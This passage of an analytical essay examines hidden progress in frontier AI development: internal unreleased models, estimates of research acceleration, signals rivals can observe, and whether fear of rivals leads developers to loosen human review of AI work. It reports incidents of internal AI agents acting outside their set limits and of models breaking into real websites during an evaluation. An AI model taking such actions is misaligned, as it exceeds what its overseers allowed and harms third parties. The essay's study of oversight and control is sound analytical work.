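- States do not know what their rivals know. Chinese hackers had access to critical American infrastructure for years before the United States discovered the operation, known as Volt Typhoon, in 2023.
- Nobody knows whether some new form of surveillance will suddenly remove these doubts or create others.

A better model does not necessarily bring a military advantage either, since new weapons often perform unexpectedly in war. Drexler concludes that no state can be justifiably confident of winning, and that this should push rivals towards agreements that protect all of them. He suggests starting with steps that let a state keep its current position, such as joint work on safety standards and on ways to verify weapons limits without exposing technical details.

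Drexler also thinks certainty could be worse than uncertainty. If one side came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that it was about to lose, it might do something extreme, such as setting off a nuclear explosion at high altitude to disable the other side's data centres without killing anyone directly. On this view, proof of a large lead would be dangerous for the leader as well.

Uncertainty about who is ahead supports cooperation only if it makes both sides modest about their chances of winning. Suppose winning a race is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, each side gives up 15 by racing, and an agreement would give each side 50. If both think they have an even chance, each expects 35 from racing and prefers the agreement. If both think they have a 70% chance, each expects 55 and prefers to race. They cannot both be right, but when neither can see the other's models, nothing forces either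 to correct its estimate.

Drexler acknowledges that rivals may interpret the same uncertainty differently, so one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. There is also little sign so far of the cooperation he expects. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the United States and China, and sees little prospect of an arms control agreement. This doesn't refute Drexler, because his argument is about what well-informed leaders should conclude, and he allows that they may turn to cooperation late.

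### The value of surprise

The difficulties above mostly affect uses of a lead that depend on other people, such as customers who buy the model or rivals who believe it exists. A developer can use a hidden model for its own research without convincing anyone, and some advantages exist only while they stay secret. Green and Long start from the fact that some military capabilities have to be secret to work.

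Cybersecurity is the clearest example in AI. A model that finds unknown software flaws is most useful to an attacker before anyone else knows about them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find such flaws by itself, and that selected partners were already using it to repair their software. In June, 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model. The timing doesn't prove that Mythos found them all. But a developer that had kept the model secret and wanted to attack would have had many more flaws to exploit, and each repair removed one.

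A company that expects its internal models to take over most of its research soon may have reason to hide its lead, even though a hidden lead wins no customers and no negotiations. If it announced the lead early, rivals might copy its methods, hire its staff or ask governments to intervene. If it waited, it might reveal the lead only once rivals could no longer catch up, so the disadvantage of secrecy would be temporary.

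A developer that cannot see its rivals' hidden work still takes a risk when it relies on surprise. A doesn't know whether B has a hidden model that has already found and repaired the same flaws. A's estimate of its lead, −2 to +6 months, includes a one in four chance that B is ahead and might surprise A instead.

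## How much research acceleration is hidden from rivals

The examples so far use assumed values for how much a developer can hide. Some real figures exist for the gap between unreleased and public models and for the speed of AI-assisted research, but most come from Anthropic.

### Models that outsiders could not use

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 but held back another model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. At the end of that month, AI Frontiers expected the second model to stay unreleased for months. Rivals knew how good it was at mathematics, but they could not test its other abilities or tell whether OpenAI's researchers were already using it.

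Rivals first learned of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, when a misconfigured system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including details of a model that the company considered its most powerful. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*, Anthropic then confirmed that selected customers were already testing it. Anthropic formally announced the model on 7 April with its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, so the leak gave rivals at least a week's notice. Anthropic's staff had presumably used the model before any customer did, so its hidden lag began before customer testing.

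At the Mythos announcement, Logan Graham of Anthropic estimated that other companies would release similarly powerful models in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Even the apparent leader could only estimate its rivals' progress to within a one-year range. OpenAI may have been closer than Graham thought. By mid-August, four months later, it was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

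Anthropic uses the name Model 2 for an internal model it does not plan to sell. Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release. It disclosed Model 2 on 14 August, in a risk report that covers events up to 15 July, so the model had existed for at least a month before outsiders learned of it.

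How far ahead Model 2 is depends on the measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter review, picks out two figures:

- On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, Model 2 is 1.5 points ahead, or about one month of progress.
- On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview.

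A rival that saw only the first figure would think Model 2 hardly mattered. The second figure suggests that Model 2 is a noticeably better research tool, but part of its advantage could be noise, because the older Mythos model beat the newer one by 4.5 points on the same test. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic never gave it the general skills that customers want.

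Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without access to the model that helped produce it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI briefed reporters in September 2026 on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. In October, OpenAI published proofs for hundreds of problems that an unreleased model had helped to produce. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the communities behind Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and its mathematical library said they had verified the result.

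A correct proof establishes a minimum for what a developer's staff and model can do together. But outsiders can't tell from it how many attempts failed, how much the mathematician contributed, or whether the model can run AI experiments well.

Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have much stronger unreleased models, which is the broadest claim about the gap between internal and public models. The report appeared a week after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. If Mills is right, a new release does not close the gap, because the company still has a better model that it has not released. The sources gave no scores, and many of them are employees who fear these models, so they may emphasize how powerful the models are. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which does not deny the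 report.

### How fast AI-assisted research runs

A strong internal model gives its developer a growing lead only if it speeds up research. Anthropic has published two kinds of evidence on this: the share of research that Claude does and estimates of the speed-up.

The share comes from an index that the company introduced in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More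 than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how Anthropic built the index in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that using AI to judge AI work is a risk and that companies have no standard method. Without one, two developers could report the same percentage even if they had automated very different amounts of research.

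Even a perfect index would not show how much research has accelerated. Suppose the shares refer to working time, with 10% of the work below AL3, 64% at AL3 and 26% at AL4, and the work Claude leads goes ten times as fast as before. The overall speed then depends on how much Claude helps with the 64%, which the index does not measure.

| Speed-up of the work at AL3 | Research acceleration overall |
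|---|---|
| none | 1.3 |
| 1.5 times | 1.8 |
| 2 times | 2.2 |

Anthropic's direct estimates fall inside this range. In its August risk report, the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A few weeks later, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

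The best outside check comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. From mid-August to late October 2026, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, they estimate that Anthropic's capabilities have grown about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks help from AI accounts for most of the speed-up and, according to the news agency AP, confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause.

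A doubled pace doesn't necessarily mean a research acceleration of 2. Research acceleration compares research with and without AI under otherwise equal conditions, but METR compared Anthropic with its own past, when the company also had fewer staff and less experience. The acceleration is 2 if AI accounts for all of the extra pace, and about 1.5 if AI accounts for just over half of it. METR's finding can therefore be reconciled with Anthropic's August estimate.

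By these numbers, an acceleration between 1.5 and 2 would turn four hidden months into a lead of roughly two to four months over a rival whose research has not sped up. At the ends of METR's range, the lead could be as small as two or three weeks or as large as eight months. But a rival that uses similar models in its own research will have sped up too, which shrinks the lead. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show how much of the speed-up is an advantage over OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

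### What public models leave out

Public models don't show all of the acceleration. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at releases could still have believed in a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. Scores from unreleased models rule that out. In the system card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, Anthropic had estimated its pace at about 1.7 times the earlier one, and METR's estimate was about 1.9. According to Globaia, an educational website, METR's figure is higher mainly because it included newer unreleased models. Over a year, the difference amounts to 2.4 months of progress at the old pace.

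Informed outsiders had also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. At those rates, four hidden months would yield at most about one extra month of progress, compared with two to four months under METR's central estimate.

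METR may have overstated the speed-up, for two reasons that AP reports METR acknowledged. The faster progress may be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He adds that, in METR's view, AI cannot yet on its own make the most important contributions to training a model.

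Other developers can't check the estimate because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports McCandlish's explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and might have given others "a roadmap" for going faster. Rivals therefore learned the approximate speed of Anthropic's research within about two weeks of the end of METR's study, but not what made it that fast.

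### Two equal releases

On 1 October, developers A and B release models that score the same on every public test. A finished its model on 1 April, and its researchers have used it since. B finished its model on 30 September. Customers find no difference between the two products, but A's research may be much further ahead after six months of using its model.

| What A did from April to September | A's progress beyond its released model |
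|---|---|
| Put half of its research capacity into safety tests, at ordinary speed | 3 months |
| Did research at ordinary speed | 6 months |
| Did research at 1.5 times ordinary speed | 9 months |
| Did research at twice ordinary speed | 12 months |

B has made no progress beyond its released model, so the right-hand column is also A's true lead. All four histories lead to the same release, so if B thought them equally likely on 30 September, it has no reason to change its mind on 1 October.

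B can look for traces of A's history in the model itself. The model's knowledge of recent events, for example, suggests when A collected the training data. But a developer may keep training a model for months after collecting most of its data, so old knowledge doesn't prove that the model was finished early. The clearest evidence would be A's next release. If A releases a model in January that is a year better than its October one, B will know that something happened in the previous nine months. By then B's information will be three months late, and B will still have to guess the cause.

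Model 2 is a real case of this. Nobody could have learned from testing Mythos 5 that Anthropic's researchers were already using a better model.

### What other signals a rival has

B doesn't have to rely on releases alone. The table gives a judgement of what each of the other signals is worth.

| Signal | What B can learn | What B still doesn't know | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The largest training run A could do, and roughly how many AI systems it could run | How A divides the computers between customers and research | Often early, because data centres take a long time to build |
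| Spending | The size of A's budget | What the money achieved | Weeks to months |
| Hiring | Which skills A wants | Whether fewer hires mean more automation or less money | Months |
| Papers | Methods and results that A chose to publish | The methods A kept | Months, or never |
| Leaks | That a model exists, and what staff think of it | Reliable measurements | Unpredictable |
| Incidents | That A has a model able to do a certain kind of damage | How A uses the model in research | Days to months |
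| Company statements | Test scores, shares of automated work and risk assessments | Whatever A left out or got wrong | A month or more |

A rival would have underestimated Anthropic's progress if it had judged by computing power, which looks like the best signal because it is hard to hide. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, so a rival relying on that growth would have expected roughly the old pace. Without Anthropic volunteering the number, the rival also could not have known that about 30,000 AI agents were at work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any moment in August.

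Outsiders could learn more from a developer's spending and hiring if they could see the details. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how far AI has taken over AI research by measuring, among other things, the share of research spending that goes to capital and how researchers divide their time. If a developer spent a shrinking share of its budget on people while its output grew, AI would probably be doing more of the work. Rivals normally see only totals. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026 and will have to publish regular accounts, but these are unlikely to separate spending on computers that run research agents from spending on those that serve customers.

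Leaks and incidents reveal what a company would have preferred to keep quiet, but a rival can't count on them. The March leak revealed that Mythos existed and how highly Anthropic thought of it, and the Hugging Face breach exposed OpenAI's stronger unreleased model. Sometimes the developer itself finds out about an incident late, so its rivals can't find out any sooner. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reviewed its own tests after that breach and discovered that in one evaluation its models had had unintended internet access 141,006 times and had broken into real websites in three cases.

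Company statements contain the most precise information, but it goes out of date quickly. Anthropic published one risk report in February 2026 and the next in August. If a developer publishes a report every six months, covering events up to a month before publication, its rivals' information is between one and seven months old. At a research acceleration of 1.5, the developer could make three and a half months of extra progress in seven months without its rivals knowing.

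A rival can combine several signals, but they often have the same source. When a leaked document, an anonymous employee and a system card all describe a model as a great advance, all three descriptions may be based on one internal test, so B would be wrong to treat them as independent confirmations.

### Why a company might overstate or understate its progress

B also has to consider what A gains from the figures it publishes.

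A developer can benefit from looking stronger than it is. After Anthropic declared Mythos too dangerous for general release, Big Technology, in *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*, asked whether "most dangerous" had become a new way to signal "most powerful", and whether Anthropic was citing danger to hide a shortage of the computing power needed to serve the public. The wave of serious vulnerabilities that organisations disclosed in June makes it less likely that the Mythos claims were mostly marketing. Still, a reputation for rapid progress attracts investors, and METR's assessment came out in the same month that Anthropic sold shares to the public. Faster progress also strengthened the case for the industry-wide slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive was calling for.

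A company may also want to look slower than it is. If rivals learn that it has sped up, they may speed up too, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions. Safety policies can encourage companies to look slower as well, because developers promise stronger precautions once their models reach certain thresholds. A developer close to such a threshold has an incentive to choose the lowest estimate it can defend. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy.

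Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey to judge the risk from automated research. METR (2026) objected that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers and recommended a larger sample. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The miscount does not prove intent. But METR could judge the report better than any competitor could, because Anthropic had also given METR an internal review and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

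A developer can also give wrong figures without knowing it. Anthropic said in August that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. If A has trouble measuring its own models, even its honest statements will mislead B.

Outside assessors can reveal some of what rivals can't see, but only where the company lets them look. In September Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during one week in July went to safety work, which it called a conservative figure. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Globaia, Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached any conclusions, so rivals have only Anthropic's own report of the 6%.

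## Whether developers that fear being behind loosen human review

A developer that suspects a rival of hidden progress can speed up by letting its AI systems do more research between human checks. In the rumour game, suspicion alone was enough for a developer to do this. Real developers also have reasons unrelated to rivals for loosening their checks, so the question is whether fear of being behind gives them a further reason.

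### What a developer gains by halving its review

In the ten-day research cycle described earlier, approvals took two days, or 20% of the cycle. The table shows how much a developer gains by halving this review time when the rest of the work runs at different speeds. Cycle lengths are fractions of the original cycle.

| Speed of the work other than review | Cycle with full review | Cycle with half the review | Gain from halving review |
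|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI help) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 93% |

Anthropic's research probably runs about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it would without AI. If human review there still takes a fifth as long as a full research cycle did before AI, halving review time would speed research up by a further 18% to 25%. Over four months, that would add one to two months of progress at the pace without AI.

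Suppose B is two months behind A and both work at an acceleration of 2. If B halved its human review, it would raise its own acceleration to 2.5 and catch up in four months, provided A did not do the same. Closing a ten-month gap this way would take 20 months. Loosening review therefore works well only against a small lead, and a developer that cannot see its rival's progress doesn't know how large the lead is.

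Less review also lets more mistakes through, and staff must repeat any research cycle that a mistake spoils. Without AI help, halving review saves time only if the extra mistakes spoil less than 10% of cycles. If AI does the other work ten times as fast, that limit rises to 36%, because repeating a cycle takes so little time. But these figures count only the mistakes that somebody notices. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that a flaw in the research can end up in a trained model, where developers may never detect it and can remove it only by training again.

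The gain from halving review time also depends on whether AI systems can do other work during review and how much work they produce for review. If they can run other experiments for half of the review time, review delays the cycle by only 10% of its old length, and halving review time gains 38% instead of 56%. If they produce so much that review takes twice as long as before, halving review time gains 71%.

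### How much human help AI systems still need

Besides reviewing work in the research cycle, people correct AI systems that have gone wrong, and a developer that left its systems alone for longer would lose some of that help. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the tasks, which ran from January to July 2026, and excluded those with unclear outcomes.

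It is hard to tell from this figure how many tasks would have failed without help, because a researcher may step in to rescue an agent or just to add a request. Bodkin and colleagues also note that such a figure doesn't separate researchers who understand the code from those who only react to a failed result.

Suppose agents succeed at 60% of long tasks with human help and at 30% without it. Without help, they would need more than three attempts per success on average instead of fewer than two. If a computer can check each attempt, for example by running a test, the extra attempts use only computing power and the developer may still benefit from removing people. If a person has to inspect each attempt, the developer saves little. So developers can most easily withdraw people from work that a computer can grade.

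OpenAI's figures on agent use are consistent with this. Researchers used agents mainly for writing code, and increasingly for technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. So in the five-step cycle described at the beginning, people still choose the ideas and decide what goes into the next large run, while the checks on code and experiments are under more pressure.

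The volume of agent work alone creates much of the pressure to loosen human review. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours than its people did. By mid-August they worked 3.1 days for every human working day. If a researcher needed ten minutes to check an hour of agent work, checking all of it would have taken less than 80 minutes a day before June and more than four hours a day in August. Researchers who kept to the same standard would have spent half their working day on review, even if OpenAI had no competitors.

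### Less review without a race

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed this process at a company that sells software to other businesses and was not trying to build frontier AI. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

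The company reached its target in the tenth month, when AI wrote about 90% of pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
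| a human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By these figures, people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. Review became thinner because the amount of code grew faster than the time people had to review it, not because reviewers became lazier.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to more bug fixes in the following two weeks. Managers could easily conclude that the lost review had been unnecessary. But the researchers warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. A mistake in AI research may also be harder to spot than a bug in business software, because a slightly worse training method still produces a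 working model.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The projects' code grew while human review comments per line fell, and accounts run by fleets of AI agents received far fewer comments per line than other accounts.

Bodkin and colleagues' evidence from inside the AI companies consists of remarks by staff. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago, but now have no real choice but to ask a second AI system to read it. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, published a scale of AI adoption and placed Anthropic on its third step. According to Bodkin and colleagues, people at that step rely on automatic reviews and manage only the exceptions.

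These remarks suggest that human review has already loosened at both companies. The reason roon gives is the amount of output, and none of the three mentions a rival. But the remarks are a few personal impressions, and staff who let an AI system read the code may not know why their managers allow it.

A company can also keep its approval rules while its reviewers understand less of what they approve. Anthropic's figure of 26% of research led by Claude uses a definition that requires a person to supervise and approve the work, but not to show that they understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick important pieces of work and require the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they couldn't explain a piece, work on it would stop until they could.

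Loosened review may be hard to reverse because staff could lose the skills it requires. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. A company that loosened review for six months because it wrongly believed it was behind might find that its staff had become worse at reviewing.

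### What people do when they see a rival

Human review shrinks even without a race, so the effect of a rival is easier to study in an experiment. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han comes closest to testing this. Its paired participants chose between Safe development and faster, riskier Unsafe development.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. Participants also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points per round. The winner could lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

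The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who dislike risk in general would choose Unsafe less often. Neither prediction held. However, the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than the other two groups.

The paper's title claims more than the data support, since being behind made Unsafe significantly more likely in only one of the four statistical models that include position. Even in that model, the effect reversed after a round in which both participants had played Unsafe, when each step of lead raised the odds of another Unsafe choice by about a fifth. One likely reason is that people who often choose Unsafe get ahead and then keep choosing it. There is much stronger evidence that participants copied a rival's Unsafe choice, an effect that was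 significant in all four models.

The stakes in the game also encourage small amounts of cheating. In a nine-round race, two participants who always play Safe tie, and each earns 59 points. If one of them plays Unsafe once, they finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, a single Unsafe round out of nine adds only a 10% chance of losing everything, so the cheater's expected score is about 99 points. AI developers sell similar products in a shared market, where a lead of half a step rarely wins a developer so much. People might react less strongly to a rival in a contest where second place also wins something.

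Participants could see their rival's position, so they did not have to guess whether the rival was ahead. The first round was the only one in which they had to act before seeing anything, and many chose Unsafe, as one would expect from people who loosen their checks in advance. But Unsafe paid more in every round regardless of what the rival did, so greed explains the choice just as well as fear does.

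An experiment could test whether uncertainty makes people choose Unsafe by hiding the rival's progress from half of the pairs. If those pairs chose Unsafe more often than the others from the second round on, uncertainty would be the cause. Present evidence suggests that people respond mainly to what a rival has done, which secrecy hides. A developer that cannot see its rival's actions might stay calmer because it sees no provocation, or it might imagine one.

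### Secrecy in simulation games

Simulation games do include secrecy, but they are much less controlled. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a tabletop exercise called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams usually played the governments of the United States and China, and two played technology companies. In each turn, a team chose policy actions and divided its research effort among projects, and could keep either choice secret from the other teams.

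Most teams used this option to deceive. A company might sign a treaty not to push AI capabilities further until safety research had caught up, and then keep doing so in secret. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, the facilitator asked each team privately whether it would comply. Usually at least one chose not to. This matches the temptation in Fudenberg and Koh's game with a hidden lag.

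The company teams also almost always raced to advance as quickly as possible even when all research was public. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, because public research or spies had revealed how close the leader was. Secrets were also hard to keep, since governments and companies hacked one another throughout.

Teams playing companies told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it themselves until the final turns. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Many players knew more about AI risk than the public does, and some worked in AI governance, so ignorance of the danger is an unlikely explanation.

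Teams in the game had victory conditions and knew that it would end after a few hours, so they had no reason to protect a reputation or fear later punishment. Real companies have reason to do both until they believe that the contest is nearly over.

The record is also thin. The observations came from three facilitators who had designed the game, and they had written notes for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not run matched games with and without secrecy, so they cannot say whether secrecy or openness led to more neglect of safety. Their account shows experienced players cheating under secrecy and racing under openness, but the games took place before AI did much of the work at real companies.

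### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some companies take their rivals into account in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy once committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since 24 February, dropped that promise and has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has the appendix.

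GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains Anthropic's argument that if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while others did not, it would fall behind, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose some of its ability to do safety research. Earlier versions of the policy already allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones, so the change was smaller than the headlines suggested. Still, Anthropic has openly cited the danger of falling behind as a reason for weakening a promise to stop.

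Anthropic cannot observe whether it has a significant lead. In the earlier example, developer A knew only that its true lead was between −2 and +6 months. If A counts a lead of at least three months as significant, the chance that it has one is 37.5%. If A pauses only when it is fairly sure that its lead is significant, it won't pause, even if its true lead is five months. If B has the same policy and the same doubts, it won't pause either.

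The effect of secrecy therefore depends on what a company's rule requires when the company is unsure of its lead. If company A had to pause unless it was 90% sure that its lead was under three months, doubt about its rival's progress would make it pause. Under a rule that requires a pause only when a lead is proven, each rival's secrecy helps to excuse the other from pausing. A company also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and it has a commercial reason to decide that it isn't.

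Estimates of a lead can also change quickly. If Anthropic had started a long pause in April 2026 because one of its employees thought rivals were six to 18 months from matching Mythos, it might have had to reconsider in August, when OpenAI's caution over Astra suggested that the gap was smaller.

When OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

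Critics objected to this clause when it appeared, as Fortune (2025) reported. It is the safer design for hidden progress, however, because a rumour about a rival's internal model would not be enough to trigger it. The trigger is a release, which is public and which OpenAI can test. But one careless release can prompt a response from OpenAI that other developers could then cite to justify their own. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits this, but safeguards can still weaken with each response.

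Both clauses cover the conditions for continuing to develop or release a model, not the review of AI systems' research work, so a company could keep to both while its engineers stopped reading code.

### The pauses of 2026

The summer of 2026 offers some evidence of what companies do in practice, beyond their stated policies. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service on which it trained its models, and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. AP reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September.

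Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It did so after incidents in which companies' internal agents had acted outside the limits set for them.

Fear of hidden progress does not always make developers loosen their controls. OpenAI stopped training without knowing how far its rivals had got. When it began its restrictions, Anthropic already had Model 2, which outsiders did not yet know about. OpenAI tightened its controls, extended its monitoring and asked for stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training.

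Pausing set OpenAI back less than it might seem, though. On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it confined work on the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. But researchers put most of the freed computers to other uses, and the computing power for other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. By these figures, the total shrank by only about 2%.

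OpenAI concludes that computing power freed by a new control will go to other research. A rival could infer from a public announcement that OpenAI had stopped, when in fact most of its researchers had moved to other experiments. The pause may still have delayed Astra, since work on weaker models is not a full substitute.

The timing also limits what we can learn from the pauses about the fear of being behind. The companies had just seen their own systems do harm, and they faced angry victims and officials. In terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger they perceived had probably risen enough to make restraint attractive whatever a rival did. We can therefore infer little from the pauses about how a developer would behave if it suspected a rival was ahead but had had no incident of its own.

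### A missing case

There is no public record of a developer that reduced human review because it suspected a rival of hidden progress. The nearest cases each lack part of what such a record would need:

- Anthropic gave competition as its reason for weakening its promise to pause. But it was worried about rivals that would openly carry on, and it changed a rule about pausing.
- OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4, according to reports that The Decoder mentioned in April 2025. Those were reviews of models, and the outlet gave no cause.
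- Engineers at AI companies read less of the code that AI writes, and those who explain why point to the amount of it.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that fear of being behind hasn't led developers to loosen human review. Companies publish almost nothing about which steps in their research need human approval, so outsiders would not notice most changes. A company would also have little reason to admit that it had acted on a suspicion, especially one that turned out to be wrong. Review can also loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it. If managers worried about a rival turn down a request to hire more reviewers, the share of code that people read will fall as output grows.

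The timing of any loosening would help show whether the amount of AI output or fear of rivals causes it. If the amount of output is the cause, review should decline soon after a company's own staff get a better model. If fear is the cause, review should also decline after news about another company, such as the March leak about Mythos. Monthly figures on the share of changes that people review and on how long agents run unsupervised would be enough for a first test. OpenAI and Anthropic have started to publish measurements of how their researchers use AI, but neither has published these monthly figures.

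## Whether revealing internal progress would reduce the pressure to race

Monthly figures on human review would help researchers find out whether developers loosen that review when they fear their rivals. It is less clear that publishing such figures, or anything else about internal models, would make rivals less afraid. A developer could reveal how capable its internal models are, how it uses them in research, how much human approval it still requires, or which methods it has discovered. The effect on a competitor depends on which of these the competitor learns.

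### What to reveal, and to whom

Suppose developer A reveals something about its internal models and developer B finds out.

| What A reveals | How this could calm B | How this could make B hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | B may have feared a larger lead than A really has | B may learn that the race is close |
| Use in research | B can estimate A's research acceleration | B may move more of its own computing power into research |
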